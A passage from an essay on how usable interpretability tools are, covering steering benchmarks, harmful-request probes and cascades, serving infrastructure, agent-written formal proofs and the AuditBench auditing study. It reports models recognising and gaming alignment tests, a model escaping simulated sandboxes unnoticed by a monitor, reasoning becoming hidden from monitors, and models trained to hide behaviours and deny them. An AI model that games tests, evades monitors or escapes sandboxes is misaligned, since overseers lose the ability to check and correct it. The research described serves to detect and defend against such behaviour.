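An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't score well by making the model write incoherently about bridges.

A separate task was to detect which texts contained a concept. The metric was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

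| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method | 0.741 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' new method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
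| Counting words | Not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting meant putting an instruction, written by another language model, in front of the request. It beat every steering method on average. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one, while the sparse autoencoder's stayed below 0.2 on both. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples, came next. LoReFT fine-tunes a model by learning to edit its activations, and Orgad and colleagues note that interpretability findings inspired this approach. Engineers may therefore benefit from interpretability research without using an interpretability tool.

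The detection results are less damaging to sparse autoencoders than they look. Wu and colleagues took each concept from an automatic description of a feature, and such descriptions are often shallow or wrong. When they used 144 labeled examples to pick the best feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the best method. Misleading labels, rather like PGP's misleading icons, therefore caused much of the problem, and better software might fix them. But anyone who has those examples can train a linear probe, which did slightly better, and choosing a better feature didn't improve steering.

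These results come from small models and one way of scoring answers. A reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. It uses AxBench's ratings to test steering on Gemma 2, with labels from Stack Exchange forums. The ranking may therefore depend heavily on the choice of concepts and labels. I would treat AxBench as good evidence that engineers should try prompting first, but not as proof that steering with sparse autoencoders can't work.

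### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made the sparse autoencoders that AxBench tested, so it had more reason than most to want them to succeed. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team used the autoencoders to detect harmful requests to the larger Gemma 2 model.

The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 examples of a different kind. Some of the harmful test prompts contained jailbreaks absent from the training examples. Other test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. A detector that had only memorized suspicious words should fail on these.

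A linear probe can use every number in an activation, while the rival detectors could use only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team expected this restriction to help, because a detector with fewer inputs is less likely to rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

But the linear probe generalized better than the autoencoder features. Its AUROC was 1.0 on the training examples and about 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. A single feature couldn't even fit the training examples well. About 20 features together fit them well but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

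Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations. These probes did almost as well as ordinary probes on familiar prompts but scored 0.048 lower on new ones. The autoencoder had apparently lost some of the relevant information, which a better interface can't restore.

Sparse autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its training data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless training prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a detector could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team corrected this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the autoencoder.

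*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods can find such flaws too. Sparse autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods did not consistently improve results.

Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool for investigating puzzling behavior. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider change in the team's work, from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress with experiments.

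### What the comparisons leave out

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disputed the team's interpretation in an online exchange. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task, so the result is weak evidence of how well autoencoders break down activations. He also argued that a probe is not really an interpretability technique if people use it only to sort prompts and never examine what it has learned.

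For an engineer, the second point is mostly about terminology. A linear probe uses a model's activations, so the experiment supports choosing a simple white-box tool over a complicated one, but it doesn't show that looking inside a model is pointless.

Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when people lack the examples needed to train a probe. Suppose we want to know whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer its user believes. If the two answers agree in all our examples, a probe can't learn the difference. A tool that displayed the model's concepts might still let a person tell the two answers apart.

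Marks and his colleagues tried something similar with a program that classified biographies, removing features related to gender without needing examples that separated gender from everything else. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Simple search was also a good substitute for the complicated tools in an Anthropic exercise on auditing models. It is plausible that such tools help when suitable examples aren't available, but these two cases don't show that they were necessary.

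### When looking inside helped

The most persuasive case is a safety evaluation that had stopped working. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's interpretability team found a list of numbers *w* that stood for this awareness of being tested. Instead of adding it to the activations, they subtracted it:

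*h*_new = *h* − *αw*

The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. A product team that looked only at the test scores would have concluded that the model never misbehaved.

This is the same operation that did worse than prompting in AxBench, but the job is different. An instruction can easily make a model mention a bridge, but telling a model that it isn't being tested may not work if the model is good at detecting tests. More realistic tests might also have exposed the problem, although a model may detect those too. The 8% figure is still uncertain. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and some of its behavior could be a side effect, since Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering makes a model worse at following requests.

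Anthropic's interpretability team now gives practical work like this more weight. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on completely understanding how models work. By December 2026 it preferred research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitors that read activations and investigations into why models misbehaved. Anthropic has used interpretability to study several incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which its written reasoning may not reveal.

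There also seems to be demand outside the teams that build the tools. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership. The talks show that OpenAI's leaders are interested, but not that its engineers use the tools.

### What the test suggests

The answer depends on the job as well as the tool:

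| Tool and job | What specialists do | Likelier barrier for others |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, to detect harmful requests | Google's team found a linear probe better | It does not help enough |
| Sparse autoencoder, to steer a model | Prompting usually does better, though this is in dispute | It does not help enough |
| Sparse autoencoder, to look for unexpected problems | Some use it, but simpler methods often work too | Unclear |
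| Steering, to reduce a model's awareness of tests | Anthropic's team uses it | Difficulty, and lack of access to activations |
| Linear probe, to detect harmful requests | Google's team recommends it | Probably neither; someone must build it into the product |

The evidence for the first row is the strongest because the specialists chose something simpler over a tool they had built themselves. They had the skills to use their own tool and a reason to favor it, so a tutorial or cleaner interface would not have changed their choice.

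Nobody seems to have run the other half of the test, which is to give engineers an easier interpretability tool and record whether they use it more. PatchLens made activation patching possible without code, but participants in its study could not choose which tool to use. Difficulty is therefore only my best guess for the fourth row.

Specialists' use of a tool is also imperfect evidence that it would help others. They may use it because they enjoy it or need it for a publication, which would make it look more useful than it is. Even if it saves them time, a product developer who needs it once a year may spend weeks learning it and never save that much time. Simpler tools would help such developers, but they could also ask a specialist.

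### Tools can stop working when the model changes

Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score shows that a test can lose its value without anyone changing it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar problem with monitors, which are usually language models that read another AI agent's actions and written reasoning to catch forbidden actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

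One reason is that newer models need to write down less of their reasoning, and a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can't flag a step the agent never wrote down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that take strong students about 40 minutes without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was problems that take about 6 minutes.

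AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But a team that had checked its monitor on an older model could have badly overestimated how well it would work on this one.

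Encryption can weaken too, but usually more slowly. A developer can use the same good algorithm for years, while an AI company may replace its model several times in one year.

White-box tools have a similar problem. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, and a new model may arrange the same information differently, so someone has to retrain and recheck the probe each time. Sparse autoencoders also need retraining, which is expensive. This work adds to *e* with every new model, even for specialists who already know how to use the tools.

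But *g* may also be rising. Prompting a model and reading its answers competes strongly with interpretability tools as long as the text reveals what people need to know. Lindsey cites the decline of written reasoning as a reason to develop monitors that read activations. An engineer who found in 2025 that reading the text was enough may have been right, but may need to check again for the next model.

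## How did interpretability tools get into deployed AI systems?

Google and the Japanese internet company Rakuten use interpretability tools to screen what people send to their AI systems, and Anthropic has tested one on a month of real traffic. These tools are all probes or closely related methods. Unlike the tools whose usefulness researchers dispute most, each does one narrow job, and most need very little compute.

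### Why an accurate probe raises so many false alarms

A linear probe scores each token by taking a weighted sum of its activations, combines the scores into one number, such as their average, and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. This takes little computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A probe that uses every layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

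Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate probe can flag mostly harmless ones. If 100 of every million requests are harmful, a probe that catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of harmless requests will flag 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. A company that blocked every flagged request would block about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one.

A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the probe would miss more attacks. Companies therefore often use a cascade, in which a slower and more accurate classifier, usually a language model, checks only the requests that the probe finds suspicious. Say that this second stage would also catch 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. It has to check only about 10,000 requests out of the million. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the probe:

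| | Harmful requests caught (of 100) | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 9,999 |
| Cascade, unrelated mistakes | 90 | 100 |
| Cascade, second stage wrong about 20% of the probe's false alarms | 90 | 2,000 |
| Cascade, identical mistakes | 95 | 9,999 |

If the two stages make unrelated mistakes, the cascade misses five more attacks but removes 99% of the false alarms. The 99% figure is probably too optimistic, because both stages may flag a student's question about a famous hack.

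Cunningham and colleagues studied a probe in Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a language model's scores than two language models' scores agreed with each other. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it is better evidence about missed attacks than about false alarms on ordinary requests.

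A cascade also allows a lower threshold for the probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate more false alarms because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In Anthropic's test, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the cascade flagged only 0.05% for refusal. That is still 500 refusals per million requests. If only 100 of those requests were harmful, at least 400 refusals would be mistakes.

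These figures come from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a new system scores real requests, but its scores don't affect users.

### How much a cascade saves

Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers used language models to check everything. They added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse 0.38% more harmless requests. Anthropic says the new cascade adds about 1% to computing costs.

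Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the cascade uses about one-fortieth of the compute needed to have a single language model check every exchange. Sending only 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage would by itself cut compute by a factor of about 18. A more efficient second-stage model probably accounts for much of the remaining reduction.

The cascade may also be harder to defeat, though the evidence is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours making 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious vulnerability. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on an earlier system. At that rate, they would have found about four in 198,000, so finding only one could be luck.

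Kramár and colleagues built a similar cascade at Google to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but gave the probe two thresholds. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap language model, to classify only those in between.

This cascade had a lower weighted error rate than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so Flash can have handled only about 2% of the work.

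The cascade could beat Flash because the two stages had different weaknesses. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. When another model disguised the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The error bars were wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

OpenAI monitors its internal AI use in a similar order, with activation probes as the first layer, followed by a language-model reviewer (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

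### Why a probe can fail on real traffic

Gemini users can paste in a whole codebase, up to about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe that averages its scores across tokens, trained on short prompts, missed about 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% in long ones. Harmless text in a long prompt can pull the average down. Suppose harmful tokens score 5, harmless tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. The probe would then miss any attack in which harmful tokens make up less than a sixth of the prompt.

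| Prompt | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest average of ten tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request of 100 tokens | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The same request among 900,000 harmless tokens | −0.999 | 5 | 5 |
| 900,000 harmless tokens, one with a stray score of 6 | −1 | 6 | −0.3 |

A probe that averages its scores across all tokens can miss a harmful request in a long prompt because most of the tokens are harmless. Using only the highest-scoring token catches the request, but a single stray high score then causes a false alarm, which is likely in a prompt of a million tokens. One of Google's probes of this type caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

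The method in the last column classifies all three prompts correctly. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that works roughly this way but also learns to give some tokens more weight than others. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but it required 22 times the computing resources because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

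A software library could offer a safer default for combining token scores, but somebody would still have to test it on the product's own traffic. One design that missed 88% of the long attacks did very well on public datasets where the test prompts resembled the training prompts. An engineer who picked it because of its results on those datasets would have had a poor probe for Gemini.

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from English and Japanese messages to its AI agent. The detector had to be trained on synthetic messages to protect customers' privacy, but it had to work on real ones. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the solution, in which a sparse autoencoder turned a small language model's activations into features and a classifier used them to label each token as a type of personal data or as not personal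 data.

On real messages, this detector found more personal data than probes that used raw activations. Most earlier comparisons had favored raw activations. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differed, including the use of Japanese and a larger gap between training data and real data. The company sells interpretability, so it had an interest in this result, but Rakuten did deploy the detector.

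Goodfire also compared it with simply asking the same small model to find the personal data. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (how many flagged items really are personal data) and recall (how many of the real items the method finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector scored 96%, compared with 51% for asking the model. Larger language models could do about as well as the detector when asked, but they cost 10 to 500 times as much.

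Goodfire also tried the conventional approach of fine-tuning a smaller language model for the task. That model matched the detector at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it at finding at least half of each item. Goodfire argues for its own method because Rakuten could add new detectors cheaply without disturbing the old ones. That is a sensible reason to choose it, but the case doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder was necessary.

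### Can a probe work without a second stage?

In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues presented the Iris Cyber Probe, which keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score for each token also depends on what came before. They trained it on more than a million labeled chunks of conversation, each containing one request, action or explanation.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, caught 72.7%. Both had been adjusted to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set.

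The gap nearly disappears if we count whole conversations. The probe flagged 94.1% of those that contained something harmful, and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. The probe's main advantage is therefore in locating the harm within a conversation. This is useful because a user may make a harmful request and get a harmless reply, which the system should let through.

The comparison also somewhat favored the probe. A language-model judge had produced the labels through a series of questions about each chunk, and the probe had learned from many such labels, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk.

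The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions (about 18), while Kimi K3 flagged one. The comparison is inexact because the probe scored every token and Kimi K3 judged whole sessions, but a company worried about interrupting paying programmers would still have a reason to keep a second stage.

### Why the serving software hides activations

A model computes its activations anyway, but the software that serves it to customers makes them hard to reach. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *ORIGAMI*, explain how this results from efforts to make models fast:

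- The software records the sequence of operations on the graphics processor once and then replays it, so the main processor doesn't have to launch each operation.
- It processes tokens from many customers' requests together in one table, and the mix keeps changing.
- It never stores some intermediate results, such as how much attention each token pays to each earlier one.

TransformerLens and NNsight run extra code from the main processor while the model works. This breaks the recorded sequence, so the main processor has to launch the operations one by one. Blum and colleagues measured the delay when each tool steered a small Llama model at a single layer:

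| Software | Increase in time between tokens | Time for an answer that normally takes 10 seconds to write |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 443% | 54 seconds |
| NNsight | 154% | 25 seconds |
| ORIGAMI | 1.2% | 10.1 seconds |

A researcher who runs a few hundred prompts can tolerate such delays, but NNsight is too slow for a company serving millions of customers, even if its engineers have learned to use it perfectly.

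ORIGAMI, a research prototype, avoids most of the delay by building the tool into the recorded sequence. The developer specifies in a few lines which layers to read or change, what to calculate, and under what condition. One example steers the model toward a refusal at layers 15 to 23 if the activation at layer 12 matches a chosen pattern closely enough. ORIGAMI inserts these steps before the model starts serving customers, and an operator can later switch them on or off without restarting the model. Across nine tools and four models, output fell by an average of 1.84%.

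ORIGAMI also rejects programs with some kinds of mistakes, such as changing a layer before calculating the condition for the change. But it can't check whether layer 12 is a sensible place to look or whether the threshold is right. Someone has to add connection points by hand for each new model design.

Some tools slow a model down or use a lot of memory even after they are integrated. Running sparse autoencoders on five layers increased the time between tokens by 13.5% to 42.8%, depending on the model. In another test, they took up 11.5 gigabytes of memory on each graphics processor, which left room for fewer customer requests. These demands are another reason probes reached live products more easily.

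Even a probe takes some computing power. Alfano and colleagues connected theirs to vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. With 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared the model's four graphics processors, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6% but required 25% more processors.

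Rakuten's detector avoids the problem by using a sidecar, a small open model that runs next to the main one and supplies the activations. Product developers who rent their main model could do the same, since the detector doesn't need that model's activations. But they would have to pay to run the second model, and they couldn't use its activations to explain why the main model behaved as it did.

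### Inspecting Claude before release

Anthropic also examines the internals of new models before releasing them. Blum and colleagues point to its published reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which describe audits using different combinations of tools. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

Researchers can use slow tools in an audit because no customer is waiting. But an audit takes more judgment than running a probe for cyberattacks, which makes the same check millions of times. For each new model, an auditor has to decide what to look for, choose a method, and work out whether a surprising result is real.

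Anthropic can rely on the people who develop the methods to carry out these audits, but most companies have no such team, so the audits do not show that the tools have become easy to use.

### Was usability solved or bypassed?

| System | Job | Who did the specialist work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini probes | Detect requests for help with cyberattacks | Google | In the public product |
| Anthropic's cascade | Detect requests for help with weapons | Anthropic | Tested on a month of real traffic |
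| Iris Cyber Probe | Detect harmful cyber requests and replies | Reflection AI | Works with serving software; tested on recorded conversations |
| Rakuten's detector | Find personal data | Goodfire and Rakuten | In use for Rakuten's AI agents |
| Claude audits | Look for unexpected behavior | Anthropic | Used before releases |

These companies spared most engineers the usability problem. A programmer who builds on Gemini does not choose the probe's layer, training examples or threshold, and may not know the probe exists. Specialists made those decisions once for everybody, much as Let's Encrypt and hosting companies took over the work of encrypting websites. Adding probes to Gemini took many people. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 by name for that work, besides the seven who wrote the paper.

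Each of the four detectors also produces a score or a label that other software can act on, so nobody has to interpret a chart of activations. Data scientists in earlier experiments misread their tools' output, and these detectors remove the step where that happened. We therefore can't tell from the deployments whether engineers have become better at reading such output.

These deployments show that a tool can reach millions of people even if hardly anyone can operate it, as long as a company has the specialists and a reason to pay them. The teams report problems with accuracy on real traffic, running costs and access to activations, but not with difficulty of use.

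But specialists are the least likely to find the tools hard to use. Companies also have more reason to publish a successful deployment than an abandoned one, so if a team without specialists had given up at the first step, we would probably never hear about it.

But specialists can't make every decision for everyone. The Iris Cyber Probe enforces one policy on cyberattacks for one model, so a hospital that wanted to detect unsafe advice about drug doses would have to train and test its own probe. Alfano and colleagues hope to develop probes that users can direct with a written description. Users would then not have to train a probe, but they would still have to decide what counts as unsafe.

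A shared threshold also suits some customers better than others. Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts in their tests, but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions. A company that builds a Gemini assistant for security staff could therefore get false alarms about ten times as often, and its engineers couldn't fix this if Google alone controls the threshold.

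## Does usability still matter when AI agents operate the tools?

An AI agent can read a manual in seconds, repair a broken script and repeat a test hundreds of times. Agents could handle many of the obstacles that kept developers from using security tools, such as the missing example that delayed some students by half an hour. If agents run the safety tools, engineers may only have to ask for the result, and it would hardly matter whether people find the tools easy to use.

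Persistence seems to be an advantage. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude submitted more than 150 attempts at making a small model less deceptive and closed 82% of the safety gap. Six experienced safety researchers, working under the same rules, closed 20% on average. But the task came with a score, so Claude could tell when it was making progress.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The best evidence for the argument comes from formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program does what a written specification requires. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step. The method is very reliable but takes a lot of skilled labor. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that even experts find such proofs time-consuming and error-prone. As recently as May 2026, Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* said that the cost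 kept most companies from using verified code in production.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on a huge number of generated inputs and wait for a crash. A fuzz test can only try some of the possible inputs. The proofs turn the same test into a statement about all of them:

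for every input *x* under 64 MB, the program run on *x* ends without crashing.

The guarantee covers only 239 test entry points and assumes a simplified model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), so it is narrower than a claim that the libraries are secure. Still, the work found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs are about 180 million lines long, which is more than any team of people would have written or could now read.

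When an AI agent writes a formal proof, nobody has to read it, because a proof checker verifies it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a language model's mistakes therefore matter little in formal verification, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. The checker gives the agent the feedback that participants in the PGP study lacked.

It is less clear how far this has spread beyond specialists. Fifteen people signed Anthropic's account of the project. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but his evidence is mostly new startups and well-known developers talking about it. Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, argues that even perfect proof-writing agents won't help if ordinary engineers don't know that verified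 code is possible or aren't comfortable enough with it to ask for it. The first part of Whitten and Tygar's definition of usability is that users know which tasks they need to perform, and an agent that waits for instructions can't make engineers aware of those tasks.

Agents may need well-designed tools too. Claude produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working on a platform called Prove2Me, which arranges all the statements in one shared tree and records which theorems depend on which. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build Prove2Me, says the platform made the proof possible. This is the builders' own judgment, but the proof needed 29,500 intermediate theorems, so a list of what was already done would plausibly help agents.

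### A proof of the wrong thing

A proof checker can't tell whether the specification says what its author meant. Suppose a programmer wants the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a language for verified programs, the line that begins with `ensures` states what the result must satisfy:

```dafny
method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this program because the specification requires only that the result not be negative. For the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0, and the proof is still valid.

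Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, looked for this kind of problem in programs written by Claude Opus 4.7. They rebuilt an earlier research system and ran it on simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no `ensures` line, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification.

The figures overstate the problem. The earlier system's instructions included an example without an `ensures` line, and Claude followed the pattern. A program would also fail this check if it stated a good requirement without referring to the separate file. The results from the researchers' own system are more telling. That system makes every program refer to its specification, but between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests, depending on the set of tasks.

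Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification and choosing what to assume. They work for a company that sells verification, but the Dafny results support their conclusion. The project on 123 libraries largely avoided writing specifications by reusing tests that people had already written for a property nearly everyone wants. Engineers who want to check whether a medical chatbot is too blunt have no such tests to reuse.

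Agents can take over part of the checking. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 agents rewrote parts of the standard Python interpreter in the proof language Lean. Before attempting any proof, the agents compared each rewritten function with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a function was accepted only after a second agent approved it. The comparison works because real Python supplies the right answers, but a team building something new has nothing to compare its work with.

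### Code that nobody asked to be secure

People who write a specification at least have to say what they want. But developers who ask an AI tool for ordinary code may not mention security, like the students who stored passwords in plain text.

Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave seven AI tools 81 descriptions of small Python programs that are easy to write unsafely. All seven tools produced code with vulnerabilities. One task was to send a visitor an image from a folder, and the tools solved it in different ways:

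```python
# Opens whatever the visitor names, including ../../etc/passwd
open("images/" + name)

# Refuses to leave the folder
send_from_directory("images", name)
```

Google's Gemini wrote code with the first flaw, while IBM's watsonx used the second function, which comes with a popular web library. The safe function protects a program even if the person or AI writing it wasn't thinking about attackers. Misuse-resistant libraries are still useful when agents write the code, provided the agents choose them.

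These results are probably a poor guide to how often current tools make such mistakes, because the models date from 2024. Most of the vulnerabilities that Morkonda and colleagues report were of critical or high severity, but largely because 75 of their 81 tasks targeted flaws with those ratings. For half of the 12 types of flaw, another language model classified the code as vulnerable or safe, and it may have produced false positives.

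Experiments with people have not settled the question either. Morkonda and colleagues cite one in which developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code, and another that found no significant difference. They also cite research showing that an attacker who tampers with an assistant's training data can make it suggest ECB, the weak encryption mode that thousands of Android apps once used by default.

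### Assistants for interpretability

Several of the choices in an interpretability experiment could go to an agent too. Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025), in *KnowThyself*, present a chat assistant that lets people upload a model and ask about it in plain language. One example is a request to show how the model "attends across tokens" for the word "she", that is, which other words it draws on when it processes that one. KnowThyself answers in four steps:

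1. A language model rewrites the request and works out what it requires.
2. A router compares the request with descriptions of the available tools and picks the closest match, here TransformerLens.
3. If the user hasn't provided a sentence, the language model makes one up, such as "Maria went to the library because she needed a book."
4. TransformerLens runs the analysis, and the language model explains the resulting chart.

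When an agent operates the tool, the user doesn't have to write code, which was a burden for the philosophy students who tried the logit lens. But the user may also overlook the choice of test sentence, which can determine the result. A sentence with two women in it would be a harder test of how the model handles "she", and a user who didn't write the original sentence may not think to ask for another. The agent's explanation could make users more likely to trust a misleading result, since data scientists already trusted misleading charts that came with no explanation.

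Prasai and colleagues say that KnowThyself includes only a few tools, handles only text, and needs to choose better between tools with overlapping uses. It shows that an assistant can run these methods on request, but they did not test it with users, so it is unclear whether people learn anything true from using it.

### What happened when an agent chose the tools

AuditBench is the most thorough test of an agent with this kind of tool. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or subtly favoring Russia's interests. For each behavior, they combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess it.

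An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups and had an extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behavior. The researchers ran every combination of model and set-up 16 times, so each set-up's success rate is based on 896 investigations.

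Three of the tools get a model to produce text it would not produce in an ordinary chat. Prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of a reply. Text completion gives it raw text to continue, outside any conversation. The researchers tested each tool in a plain version, where the agent wrote the inputs, and in a scaffolded version, where a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results.

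| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, plain | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The plain tools made no useful difference, although they could reveal the same evidence as the scaffolded ones. The second model was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the scaffolding did not add a more capable model. It did add many more test results, which probably explain some of the gain. An engineer would get both benefits from the same design change.

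White-box tools had mixed results. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models that had received the stronger training against confessing, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Gains on individual models could be much larger. The agent discovered one model's hidden skepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance, and in 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling.

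Scaffolding did not always help. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points, and a better interface to the same tools would probably not have changed that.

### Why good tools did not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons why a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent.

In two-thirds of the investigations that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues add that agents often used even a productive tool only 5 to 10 times before going back to ordinary chat. Agents also used tools badly, for example by prefilling an answer with words the model would have said anyway. Developers leave tools unused too, but many of them had tried a scanner and found it tedious, whereas the agents seem to have stuck with what they already knew how to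 do, like the students who worked with Spring and never turned to its password tool.

Other tools distracted the agent. When it could read summaries of Petri's tests, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of these investigations it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. It became better at spotting a model that gave in to users who were wrong (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17) but worse at spotting one that cared strongly about animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). When the researchers steered models toward honesty, the models' answers described faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

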